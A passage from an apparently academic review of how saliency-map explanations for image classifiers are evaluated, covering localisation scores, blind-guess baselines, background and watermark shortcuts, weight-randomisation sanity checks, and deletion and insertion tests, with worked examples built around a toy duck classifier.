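In *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, Dabkowski and Gal (2017) calculated the scores of fixed boxes on the same ImageNet test. A box around the whole image has a localisation error of 59.7%, so it is right for 40.3% of the images. An object's box always lies inside the whole-image box, so their IoU is the fraction of the image that the object's box fills, and the guess is correct whenever that fraction is more than half. A centred box covering half the image's area has a lower error, 46.3%.

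Several published methods compare poorly with these guesses. CAM had an error of 48.1% and LRP 57.8%, both worse than the centred box. The contrastive map's error of 57.0% was less than three percentage points better than that of a box around the entire photograph. Dabkowski and Gal's method, which trains a second network to mark the regions that the classifier needs, had an error of 36.9%. That is a real improvement on the centred box, but it should be judged against a baseline of about 46% rather than 100%.

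Baselines also vary between papers. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) recomputed them on 50,000 images with bounding boxes, held out from ImageNet's training set. The whole-image box had an error of 50.9% and a centred box covering half the area had 68.1%, which reversed the order of the two guesses. Switching from validation to training images seems too small a change to explain a gap of more than 20 points for the centred box, and details of the scoring may also have differed. Whatever the cause, a baseline has to be computed on the same images and with the same code as the results it accompanies, rather than copied from another paper.

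Phang and colleagues also measured the F1 score, which combines the share of marked pixels that are inside the box with the share of the box that is marked. Marking the entire image scored 59.8 and the best of their trained methods on those images scored 64.7, so only about five points separated a useless map from the best available one.

### Relevance mass accuracy

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) proposed a score without a threshold in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, which tests explanations on computer-generated scenes. It is the share of the map's total importance that lies inside the mask:

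relevance mass accuracy = (sum of importance inside the mask) / (sum of importance over the whole image).

For the duck map this is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70. Arras and colleagues object to IoU because it favours maps that cover the whole object, although a trained classifier may rely on only part of it. A map that put all its importance on the head would have a mass of 1 but an IoU of at most 0.25.

A map that gives every pixel the same importance has a mass equal to the object's share of the image. That share is 0.20 for the duck and would be 0.36 for an average-sized object in ImageNet. A mass of 0.4 may therefore be excellent for a small object and almost worthless for a large one.

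The formula works only if no pixel has a negative value, but LIME and many other methods produce negative values. If each water pixel in the example had −0.02 instead of 0.02, the total importance would be 0.40 and the share inside the mask would be 0.70 / 0.40 = 1.75, although a share cannot exceed 1. Setting the negative values to zero gives a score of 1, and dropping their signs gives 0.70 again. Researchers have no agreed rule for handling negative values or for combining the three colour values of each pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of doing this and reported the best result for each method. This treats the methods equally, but it shows only their best performance, and someone without masks could not tell which way gives the best result.

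With superpixel explanations, the researcher must also decide how to turn each superpixel's number into pixel values. Suppose an explanation gives 0.6 to the duck's head, which has 5 pixels as before, and 0.3 to the water, which has 15. If every pixel receives its superpixel's full number, the head adds up to 3 and the water to 4.5, so the mass is 3 / 7.5 = 0.40. If the pixels in each superpixel split its number evenly, the mass is 0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67. The results differ because the first method gives extra weight to large superpixels.

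Raatikainen and Rahtu (2022) used the same formula in *The Weighting Game*, but first widened each mask slightly because the edge of an object may help a classifier recognise it. Their examples show that the pointing game ignores how much of a map's mass is on the object. A map for "zebra" with 61.6% of its mass on the zebra and a map for "person" with 14.7% on the person both count as hits. A map for "horse" with 64.6% of its mass on the horse counts as a miss because its highest pixel falls just outside the mask.

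The difference also affects dataset averages. On COCO, Layer-CAM had nearly equal pointing scores with VGG16 (34.5%) and ViT-B/32 (34.2%), but the share of mass inside the mask was 22.3% for VGG16 and 30.6% for ViT-B/32. Raatikainen and Rahtu suggest that the pointing game hides how blurred the maps from older convolutional networks are. For objects smaller than a tenth of the image, none of their combinations put more than 13.8% of the mass on the object.

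Arras and colleagues also proposed relevance rank accuracy, which is the share of the map's K highest pixels that fall inside the mask, where K is the number of pixels in the mask. For the duck, the 20 highest pixels are the head and the water, so the score is 5/20 = 0.25. The object's size sets the cut-off, so there is no arbitrary threshold, but the score is still sensitive to small changes in the map. The water pixels are less than 0.007 higher than the rest of the duck, and a tiny change that put them below it would raise the score from 0.25 to 1.

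### Pixel average precision

The remaining score combines the results from all thresholds instead of choosing one. Choe and colleagues introduced it for datasets with masks. At any threshold,

precision = (kept pixels on the object) / (all kept pixels),

recall = (kept pixels on the object) / (all pixels of the object).

A high threshold usually gives high precision and low recall, because the few pixels that remain are mostly on the object but leave much of it uncovered. Pixel average precision lowers the threshold step by step, multiplies the precision at each step by the increase in recall since the previous step, and adds up the products.

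For the duck map, the head comes first, with a precision of 5/5 = 1 and a recall of 5/20 = 0.25. Adding the water lowers the precision to 0.25 but does not increase recall, so this step contributes nothing. Adding the rest of the duck brings the precision to 20/35 = 0.57 and the recall to 1. The total is

1 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.57 × 0.75 = 0.68.

Under pixel average precision, a constant map scores the object's share of the pixels, which is 0.20 here. Phang and colleagues' results agree with this. On Open Images, marking everything and marking nothing both scored 27.2 out of 100, and the centred box scored 36.7. Their better methods scored about 60, so pixel average precision separates them from blind guesses much more clearly than the F1 score does.

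Choe and colleagues pool the pixels from all images of a class and apply each threshold to the whole pool. The score therefore doesn't depend on any one threshold, but it does depend on how the researcher rescales each map beforehand. A map gets a perfect score only if it ranks every pixel of the object above every pixel outside it. If the classifier relies only on the object's head, a map that accurately shows this will lose points for ranking the feet too low.

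Li, Bai and colleagues (2020) use only the precision, at a threshold of half the maximum, in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*. The duck map is perfect by this measure because only the head remains. The study tested seven methods on PASCAL VOC and COCO, including RISE, which hides random parts of an image many times and averages the masks, weighted by the resulting class scores. RISE was among the best in the pointing game and the worst in precision, because its maps peak in the right place but also scatter a lot of importance across the background. Li and colleagues also point out that when either score is poor, nobody can tell whether the explanation method failed to show what the classifier used or the classifier never learned to recognise the object.

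### CAM and its successors under equal conditions

According to Choe and colleagues, the apparent progress in weakly supervised localisation since CAM came partly from fixed thresholds. CAM's maps have a sharp peak, for example on a duck's face, while some later methods produce flatter maps. At a fixed threshold, a flatter map gives a larger box, which makes the method look better. When each method uses its own best threshold, the boxes are about equally good.

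For datasets with boxes, Choe and colleagues try every threshold and report the highest share of images with a correct box. They average this share over three standards of correctness, an IoU of at least 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. Since a map can have several bright areas, they draw a box around each and count the one that fits best. Using the best threshold for each method is fair to all of them, but finding it requires the annotations. The score therefore measures how good the boxes could be, and a user who has to guess the threshold will usually get worse ones.

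Their centre baseline is a smooth bump that is highest in the middle of the image. In the following table, the ImageNet column shows box scores and the other two columns pixel average precision, each out of 100 and averaged over three networks:

| Method | ImageNet | CUB | Open Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre baseline | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 |
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 |
| Network trained on a few annotated images | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 |

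CAM beats the baseline by 13.5 points on ImageNet, so its maps contain information about where objects are. Hide-and-Seek, the best of the later methods on ImageNet, beat CAM by only 0.2 points there and trailed it by 1.9 on CUB, and these differences varied widely between networks. The choice of rescaling formula mattered more. For the VGG network on ImageNet, the ADL method scored 0.2 points below CAM with one common formula and 2.3 points above it with another.

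The last row of the table is a network that Choe and colleagues trained to predict which pixels belong to the object, using only 10 annotated images per class for ImageNet, 5 for CUB and 25 for Open Images. It outscored CAM on all three datasets, but its output doesn't explain any classifier's decision because it isn't computed from one. A program can therefore get the highest localisation score without being an explanation method.

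Phang and colleagues found a milder version of this among real explanation methods. They trained a network to mark the regions that a classifier needs, using either one fixed classifier or a pool of classifiers that kept changing during training. The version trained on the pool had the lower localisation error, 33.4% compared with 35.7%. In principle it is also less faithful, because it is trained to find anything that some classifier might use, and they warn that it may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. They still used localisation error to select the best design at each stage.

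Choe and colleagues also scored several saliency methods on Open Images, using the same trained networks as for CAM. Plain gradients averaged 54.8 and Guided Backpropagation 54.2. Integrated Gradients, which averages the plain gradients over a series of copies of the image that fade to black, reached 57.5. All three scored above the centre baseline of 46.7 and below CAM's 60.5.

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, did much worse. It scored below the centre baseline when applied to Guided Backpropagation. It is unclear whether it beat the baseline when applied to plain gradients, because the paper gives its average as 44.4 in the table but 49.6 in the text. SmoothGrad is meant to make gradient maps less noisy and easier to read, but evidently a cleaner map doesn't necessarily match the object better.

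The researchers blurred all the gradient maps heavily before scoring them, because a wide blur had improved the results in preliminary tests. Blurring fills the gaps between scattered bright pixels, so the map covers the object more evenly, but it also erases any information about which small details the classifier responded to. This is a harmless improvement if the map is only used to locate objects, but it raises the map's score while making it less informative about the classifier.

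### Which scores are still in use

The pointing game is ten years old and still common. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey covering explanations of object detectors, describes it as widely adopted and says that recent studies often use its "energy-based" variant. This variant has the same formula as relevance mass accuracy, but researchers often apply it to boxes instead of masks. *PhaseWin Search Framework Enable Efficient Object-Level Interpretation* (2025) reports both the original and energy-based scores for superpixel explanations, and lists them under localisation, separately from its faithfulness tests.

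Relevance mass accuracy now appears under several names. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) calls it attribution localisation and uses it with ImageNet-S masks to compare methods that trace a prediction back through the network. The paper also uses localisation to choose among settings of its own method. The method scores 0.711 at the chosen setting, and treating one part of the network differently lowers the score to 0.624. Choosing settings this way makes sense only if better agreement with the mask means a better explanation, and that assumption is in doubt.

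Papers also still use IoU, usually alongside a mass score. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports both on 50 ImageNet-S classes, for models that process images and text together. It finds that the two scores follow the same trend. Its starting model has an average IoU of 28.8% and a mass of 34.2%. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) combines the two scores in a study of electrical signals, where the annotation marks a stretch of time instead of an area. It sets the IoU threshold so that the kept region is as long as the true one. With that threshold, IoU adds nothing to relevance rank accuracy, because a rank accuracy of r always gives an IoU of r / (2 − r). For the duck map, the IoU is 0.25 / 1.75 = 0.14.

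Recent refinements mostly try to make scores depend less on the object's size and position. *CE-FAM* (2025) observes that a random map's IoU rises with the share of the image the mask covers, and proposes Normalized Region Accuracy, which puts large and small regions on a common scale. *AIM* (2025) instead changes the photographs, measuring relevance mass on Hard ImageNet, a set of 15 classes such as "snorkel", "seat belt" and "hockey puck" in which the object is often small or off-centre. A map that just highlights the centre should score poorly on such photographs, so a high score is better evidence that the map locates the object. Five separate checks confirmed each of the dataset's 750 test images.

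Dabkowski and Gal had already tried a more radical change, a score that consults the classifier. They crop the image to the box that the explanation suggests, enlarge the crop and run the classifier on it. If a is the crop's share of the image's area and p is the probability of the class for the crop, then

saliency metric = log(max(a, 0.05)) − log(p),

where lower is better. A small crop that the classifier still recognises gets a good score, whether or not it matches the annotation. In their test the whole image scored 1.366, the centred box 0.645, the new method 0.318 and the annotated boxes 0.284. But when Phang and colleagues repeated the measurement with another network, the centred box scored −0.09, better than nearly all the methods they had trained. A blind guess can therefore win even when the classifier takes part in the scoring, as long as the photographs have their subject in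 the middle.

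## Can a correct explanation miss the object, or a wrong one hit it?

Scoring an explanation against an object annotation makes sense only if the classifier uses the whole object and nothing else. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, acknowledge the "nothing else" part of this premise. They write that comparing a map with a human mask assumes the model doesn't use the object's surroundings, and that when it does, a faithful map should highlight them. The duck classifier described earlier breaks both parts of the premise, since it uses the water and doesn't use the feet. But that classifier is made up, and the premise might still hold well enough for networks trained on real photographs.

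### When water is better evidence than feet

Choe and colleagues prove that even perfect knowledge of the evidence may not be enough to outline an object. Imagine cutting every photograph into small patches, each showing one thing from a finite list, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet, water or sky. Each kind of patch gets the score

s(patch) = p(duck | patch),

which is the probability that a patch of this kind comes from a photograph labeled "duck". CAM can only estimate this probability, but the proof assumes that we know it exactly. To locate the duck, we choose a threshold and mark every patch whose score reaches it.

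According to the lemma, a threshold that marks the duck and nothing else exists if and only if

p(duck | object patch) / p(duck | background patch) ≥ 1

for every pairing of an object patch with a background patch. The proof is short. If the condition holds, set the threshold to the highest score of any background patch. Every object patch then scores at least that much and no background patch scores more. (The lemma assumes that scores vary continuously, so exact ties don't matter.) In the other direction, if some threshold separates the two groups, every object patch is at or above it and every background patch is at or below it, so no ratio can be less than 1. A single kind of background that predicts "duck" better than a single part of the duck is enough to make the task impossible.

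Suppose that half the photographs in a collection show ducks. Water fills 30% of the patches in the duck photographs and 5% in the others. Feet fill 1% and 0.5%, because other birds have similar feet. Then

p(duck | water) = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05) = 0.86,

p(duck | feet) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.67.

Both probabilities are correct, but any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, so no threshold produces the outline of the duck.

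Choe and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show where the problem comes from:

p(duck | feet) / p(duck | water) = [p(feet | duck) / p(water | duck)] ÷ [p(feet) / p(water)].

The first bracket is small because duck photographs show far more water than feet. One remedy is to collect duck photographs in which the feet take up more space. The other is to add photographs of water without ducks, which makes the second bracket smaller. If we add enough photographs of empty ponds that water also fills 30% of the patches in the photographs without ducks, p(duck | water) drops to 0.5, below the 0.67 for feet. A threshold between these two values then separates feet from water, even though the duck photographs still contain thirty times as much water as feet.

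Choe and colleagues conclude from the lemma that no method trained only on image labels can find the object in such cases. That goes further than their proof, which covers only methods that threshold this one probability. A method that also assumed that objects are compact might do better. The lemma also describes associations in a collection of photographs, one patch at a time, while a trained network combines patches and may not have learned to use the water. The lemma shows that a correct account of the evidence can miss the object, but experiments are needed to find out how often this happens.

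### Taps, ski poles and watermarks

Zhang and colleagues show two "typical failure cases" of their pointing method. In one photograph, the map for the sink marked the tap, and in another, the map for the skis marked the ski poles. They explain that these things often appear together. But if the network recognises sinks partly by their taps, a map that marks the tap is a correct explanation, and the pointing game counts it as a miss.

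Petsiuk and colleagues found some independent evidence that networks do this. They studied object detectors, which name the objects in a photograph and draw a box around each. Their method, D-RISE, hides random parts of the photograph thousands of times and records how much a given detection changes. They averaged the resulting maps over all detections of each COCO category. For "sink", the area above the sink was important. They realised only after seeing this that COCO's annotators had left the tap out of the sink's outline. D-RISE also marked the poles when a detector found skis. Zhang and colleagues used a different network, so these results make it likely, but not certain, that the two "failures" were faithful.

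Zhang and colleagues interpreted a similar map differently elsewhere in the same paper. For a classifier trained on web images, their map for "father" concentrated on the child. They took this as a sign that the classifier's concept of a father depends on the presence of a child, and did not call it a failure. They did not compare the map with an annotation, so it could not be scored as a miss.

Explanation methods sometimes disagree about how much an object's surroundings matter to the classifier. In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to mark the regions that a classifier needs and compared its maps with those of five other methods on PASCAL VOC. In a photograph of a train, all the methods marked the tracks. In a photograph of a boat, their own map covered parts of the boat and much of the water, Grad-CAM marked only the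 water, and iGOS++ marked mostly the boat. Scoring these maps against a mask of the boat would favour iGOS++ even if the classifier had relied on the water.

The evidence may also have nothing to do with the scene. Some of PASCAL VOC's horse photographs carry a small text tag naming their source. Petsiuk and colleagues recount that Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered a classifier's saliency maps in 2019, and one cluster showed that the classifier relied on this tag. A map that marked only the tag could be a correct explanation of the answer "horse", but it would miss in the pointing game and have a relevance mass of 0. Petsiuk and colleagues tried the same clustering on COCO and found no comparable shortcut.

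In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical medical case in which every X-ray with a tumour has a small cross at the bottom and a classifier learns to look for the cross. A doctor shown a map of the cross would probably call it a bad explanation. They argue that ImageNet has a milder form of this problem, because some bird species appear only against certain backgrounds, such as trees. The bird's outline can't be the ground truth for such a class, since the classifier may also be using the trees.

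### How much do classifiers rely on backgrounds?

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues measured this in *Noise or Signal* (2020) by separating objects from their backgrounds. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad groups, such as dog, bird, insect and vehicle, with 450 test photographs in each. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds, or removed the objects and kept the backgrounds. Random guessing among the nine groups would be right 11.1% of the time.

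Networks trained on backgrounds alone reached an accuracy of about 40–50%, even on the unaltered photographs. ImageNet's backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about the label. That doesn't show that a network trained on whole photographs uses it, so Xiao and colleagues also tested networks trained in the usual way. These are the accuracies, in per cent, of a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet and another trained only on the nine groups:

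| Test photographs | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on the nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.2 | 96.3 |
| Object on a background from its own group | 82.3 | 89.9 |
| Object on a background from a random group | 76.3 | 75.6 |
| Background only | 17.8 | 43.6 |

The difference between the two middle rows measures the effect of a misleading background, which is 6.0 points for the network trained on all of ImageNet and 14.3 for the other. Comparing the random backgrounds with the unaltered photographs would exaggerate this effect, because cutting and pasting itself lowers accuracy. The ImageNet network lost 13.9 points even when the new background came from the right group.

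Some backgrounds are much more misleading than others. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the network name the background's group instead of the object's. The most misleading insect background made a network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects. These figures describe the worst cases and are weak evidence about ordinary photographs.

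Xiao and colleagues estimated how often a network needs the background to get the right answer, which is more relevant to explanations. The share was about 35% of photographs for networks trained on a small set of photographs from the nine groups. They counted photographs that the network got right when unaltered but wrong when the object was on a random background. This probably overstates the need, since the new background can mislead the network and the pasting can cause errors. For the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the share can't exceed 23.7%, because it got all the other objects right on random backgrounds. But getting the answer right without the original background doesn't prove that the network ignored it in the original photograph. The object and the background may each have been sufficient, as with a rule that accepts either the head or the water.

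Among the five ImageNet networks in the study, the least accurate had the largest gap between matching and random backgrounds, 13.6 points, and the most accurate had a gap of 7.8 points. If that trend continued after 2020, newer classifiers rely less on backgrounds. But ResNet-50 is still commonly used to test explanation methods, so its results remain relevant.

Xiao and colleagues also trained a network on objects with random backgrounds. Its accuracy on backgrounds alone fell to 15%, close to guessing, and in two example photographs its saliency maps marked more of the object than those of an ordinary network. If this holds for more photographs, a localisation score can rise because the network has changed, without any improvement in the explanation method.

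### When part of the object is enough

A classifier that ignores the background may still use only part of the object. D-RISE's maps showed that detectors relied on a cat's face more than its body and recognised a laptop by the Apple logo. On average, the upper body mattered most for "person", while for "giraffe" the importance was spread over the whole animal. An object mask used as ground truth marks the whole object as important in every category.

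Stalder and colleagues scored maps against masks of the whole object, but concede that an explanation should cover only the parts relevant to the classifier, such as the face instead of the whole body. Their maps of animals often concentrated on heads, perhaps because most training photographs of animals show the head unobstructed. If the network recognises cats by their faces, a map of the whole cat overstates what it uses. Someone who believed that map would expect the network to still recognise a cat whose face is hidden.

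Some of Stalder and colleagues' results suggest that networks can recognise an object from less than the whole of it. They used a version of Dabkowski and Gal's saliency metric, which gives lower, better scores to small regions that still let the classifier recognise the class. With the VGG-16 network on PASCAL VOC, the true outlines scored −0.98, while their own maps scored −1.32, Grad-CAM's −1.41 and iGOS++'s −1.88. The smaller regions evidently kept enough of the classifier's confidence to make up for what they left out. The metric treats any region smaller than 5% of the image as 5%, so these results don't show how little of the object would be enough.

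The highest IoU on the same photographs and network, 39.9%, instead belonged to an adapted version of Dabkowski and Gal's method, which produces large maps. Stalder and colleagues tested how specific such maps are by showing the classifier only the region marked for "dog" in photographs of cats. A map that isolated the evidence for "dog" would remove the cat. With the adapted method, the classifier still gave "cat" an average probability of 59.2%, compared with 6.3% for Stalder and colleagues' own maps. The method with the best overlap was therefore much worse at showing which region belonged to which class.

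A map that marked the whole photograph had an IoU of 33.7%, higher than Grad-CAM's 28.8% and RISE's 28.6%. Another score was the share of pixels on which the map and the mask agree. On COCO, a blank map scored 70.4%, higher than any of the six methods with either network. Neither map contains any information about the classifier.

### Why a duck, and why a duck rather than a goose?

Even for one classifier and one photograph, the correct explanation depends on the question. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies questions in two ways. A pointwise question asks why the classifier chose a class, and a contrastive question asks why it chose that class rather than another. Either kind can be about a single class, such as "husky", or a group of classes, such as "dog". Fur texture may explain why the classifier chose "husky" rather than "shih-tzu" but be irrelevant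 to why it chose "dog" rather than "cat".

Suppose the duck classifier also has a "goose" score, which adds 0.6 for a goose's head and 0.3 for water. The photograph of the duck beside the pond then scores 0.9 for "duck" and 0.3 for "goose", a lead of 0.6. Hiding the water lowers both scores by 0.3 and leaves the lead unchanged. Hiding the duck's head reduces the "duck" score to 0.3 and the lead to zero.

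| Region | Importance for "why a duck?" | Importance for "why a duck rather than a goose?" | Inside the duck's mask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Water | 0.3 | 0 | No |
| Feet | 0 | 0 | Yes |

Both columns are correct, but a localisation score compares them with the same mask. If each region's importance is divided among its pixels, the contrastive answer has a relevance mass of 1, while the pointwise answer has only 0.67 because it correctly includes the water.

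This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues' contrastive maps did so well in the pointing game. The subtraction that produces them can remove background as well as other objects. A contrastive map then hits its target more often, but it also measures something different from the maps it outscored.

Elisha and colleagues propose a separate score for each question. To test an explanation of why the classifier prefers "duck" to "goose", they black out the most important 10% of pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step they subtract the probability of "duck" from that of "goose", then take the area under the resulting curve. A high score means that hiding the marked pixels shifts the classifier towards "goose". The score measures an effect on the classifier and needs no mask, but it depends on how the network responds to black patches.

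Elisha and colleagues tested ten methods on four networks, adapting the methods to each question. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did better than SHAP in an ordinary removal test but worse in the contrastive one (13.5 compared with 15.9), so the choice of question can change which method looks better. They also found higher scores for questions about groups than about single classes, and concluded that groups are easier to explain. That conclusion is less secure because each question has its own scoring formula, and the formulas have different ranges.

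### Maps that hit the object without depending on the network

The opposite mistake is a map that falls on the object but reveals little about the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests for such maps. The model parameter randomisation test replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers and recomputes the map. A network with random weights can't tell a duck from a tennis ball, so if the map stays the same, it can't be showing what the trained network had learned. For Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, Adebayo and colleagues started at the output and randomised one block of layers after another in 17 steps. They also randomised individual layers separately.

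The data randomisation test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network on them, which can fit these labels only by memorising them. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks this way on MNIST and Fashion MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, until they fitted more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks did no better than chance on new images. An explanation method that reflects the link between images and labels should produce different maps for such a network than for one trained on the true labels.

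Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative derivatives on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed, no matter how many layers had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, also failed.

For Integrated Gradients, the result depends on how one compares the maps. After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the rank correlation between the absolute values of the old and new maps stayed high. When they kept the signs of the values, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. A user who looks only at where the map is bright would notice little difference between the maps of the trained network and those of a partly random one.

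Adebayo and colleagues explain part of this with a very small network. It slides a filter of 3 by 3 weights over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative at pixel (i, j) is

sum over k and l from −1 to 1 of a(i + k, j + l) × w(k, l),

where w(k, l) is a weight of the filter and a is 1 wherever the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. Across an even patch of sky, a is the same everywhere, so the derivative is constant. At an edge, some of the nine values are 1 and others 0, so the derivative changes and the edge appears in the map. This happens even when the weights are random. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no classifier at all, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

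Other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, or do something close to it. A black pixel has the value 0, so its importance is 0 whatever the gradient is. MNIST's digits are on a black background, so these maps always fall on the digit. If we replaced the gradient with random numbers and ignored the signs, the relevance mass inside the digit would still be 1.

Photographs are less extreme, but a sharp object in front of a blurred background contains most of the edges in the picture, so a map of edges can match the object's mask fairly well. Guided Backpropagation fails the randomisation tests and plain gradients pass them, yet their localisation scores were within a point of each other in Choe and colleagues' comparison on Open Images. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) likewise describes the guided methods as doing better on other measures but unable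 to help users understand how a model behaves.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022) criticises the version of the test that randomises weights from the output layer down. The original paper notes that a network with random weights still transforms an image in non-trivial ways because of its architecture. Some resemblance between the maps before and after randomisation is therefore expected, and there is no obvious point at which it becomes too much.

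When a network's weights are randomised, a map may also look different mainly because it has become noisy. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the tests with eight methods and found that all those that leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to random weights. But it also suggests that random weights make the network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier, and that the results depend on how the weights are randomised.

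Failing the weight test is good evidence against a method, but passing it shows very little. Fresh random noise would pass, because it changes completely each time. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity after randomisation and takes this as a sign that the marked regions "are indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, since noise would get the same result. Adebayo and colleagues claim less for their tests, describing them as a way to rule out unsuitable methods before using them.

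### What can agreement with an annotation still be used for?

If a map falls outside the object, the classifier may be relying on a shortcut, and Stalder and colleagues suggest that maps like the one of the train tracks can quickly expose such biases. Petsiuk and colleagues tested this by planting a shortcut. They put a blue dot at the top left corner of every fire hydrant's bounding box in COCO and trained a detector on the modified images. When they moved the dot away from the hydrant, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant where there was none, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot.

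This use reverses the meaning of the score, because a map that misses the object is now the informative one. It also requires an explanation method that we already trust. Otherwise a low score could mean that the classifier uses a shortcut or that the map is wrong. A high score doesn't rule out shortcuts, because they can lie inside the annotation, like the logo on the laptop. Even the blue dot, which sits on the corner of the box, could count as a hit in a pointing game that uses boxes with a 15-pixel margin.

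Even on one fixed network, the score doesn't compare explanation methods fairly, because it can rank a wrong map above the correct one. Stalder and colleagues defend such comparisons, arguing that several mask-based scores together still provide a standardised assessment. But for the duck classifier, the correct map has a relevance mass of 0.67, while a map that wrongly colours the whole duck evenly has a mass of 1.

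Large differences between methods can still be informative when a network relies mostly on objects. In Petsiuk and colleagues' test on COCO, the highest pixel fell inside the object's box for 96.6% of detections with D-RISE and 52.3% with Grad-CAM. The gap reflects a real fault, since Grad-CAM with this detector marks all objects of similar categories instead of the one in question, so its map for one person also highlights the others. Part of D-RISE's lead may come from also explaining where the detector drew the box, because hiding the object directly affects the box's position. A gap of one or two points would be much weaker evidence, because a difference in how the methods treat context or parts could easily produce it.

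Such a defence is unnecessary when the task is to find the object. Choe and colleagues set out to evaluate object localisation, so the annotation is the right answer, and a map that includes the water is wrong however well it describes the classifier. Zhang and colleagues say that their ultimate goal goes beyond explaining a classifier's decisions to locating things in photographs, and marking the tap is a failure for that purpose. Their scores can therefore show that a map finds sinks well, but not whether it correctly explains how the network recognised one.

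## Is removing pixels a better test than comparing with a mask?

A removal test hides or restores parts of an image in the order of importance the explanation assigns them and records how the classifier's output changes. It needs no annotation, so the water beside a duck counts as important if hiding it lowers the "duck" score. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, argue for such tests because an explanation that correctly marks the road as important gets no credit for it when scored against a box around the car.

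### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two removal tests that are still widely used. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and plots the probability of the class against the share of pixels removed. If the explanation identifies the pixels the classifier relies on, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. Insertion starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. If the explanation is good, the probability rises early and the area is large.

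The duck classifier, which adds 0.6 for a visible head and 0.3 for visible water, can serve as an example. Suppose a photograph consists of four regions of equal size: head, feet, water and sky. The correct explanation ranks the head first and the water second, while an explanation that follows the duck's mask puts the feet ahead of the water. These are the scores as deletion proceeds:

| Order of removal | Nothing removed | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area under the curve |
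|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head, water, feet, sky (correct) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Head, feet, water, sky (follows the mask) | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Sky, feet, water, head (reversed) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.71 |

Each step contributes its width times the average of the scores at its two ends. For the correct order, the steps add up to 0.25 × (0.9 + 0.3)/2 + 0.25 × (0.3 + 0)/2 = 0.19. Deletion therefore ranks the correct explanation above the wrong one, which follows the mask. Relevance mass, the share of importance inside the mask, reverses that ranking.

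Insertion also ranks the correct order higher, with an area of 0.71 compared with 0.64 for the order that follows the mask. For this classifier, the deletion and insertion areas for any order add up to 0.9, because hiding a region lowers the score by exactly as much as showing it alone would raise it. Deletion and insertion always rank orders the same way for a classifier that adds up its evidence, as long as they use the same fill.

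Deletion and insertion can disagree when regions substitute for each other. Suppose the classifier scores 0.9 whenever the head or the water is visible, and an explanation ranks the head first and the water last. Insertion gives an area of 0.79, the best possible, because the head alone restores the full score. Deletion also gives 0.79, but there it is the worst possible, because the score stays at 0.9 until the water is removed. *Are Objective Explanatory Evaluation metrics Trustworthy?* (2024) links deletion to necessity and insertion to sufficiency. The head in this example is sufficient but not necessary.

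Similar disagreements occur with real networks. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied how finely its method divided 1,000 ImageNet photographs and found that sharper maps did better on deletion, while coarser ones did better on insertion. This fits its finding that RISE, whose maps are spread out, does especially well on insertion. The paper prefers deletion because it starts from the real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a black image. That is a reason to trust the early part of the deletion curve, but the images in the later part are as far from real photographs as those at the start of insertion.

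Both tests use only the order of the pixels. An explanation that gives the head 0.6 and the water 0.3 gets the same result as one that gives them 0.9 and 0.01, so neither test can check whether the amounts are right.

### Removing whole regions

Rieger and Hansen (2020), in *IROF*, remove superpixels instead of single pixels. IROF stands for "iterative removal of features". It averages the explanation's values within each superpixel, ranks the superpixels, and replaces them one after another with the average colour of the dataset. After each step it divides the class score by the original score:

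retained share after l steps = f(x with the top l superpixels replaced) / f(x).

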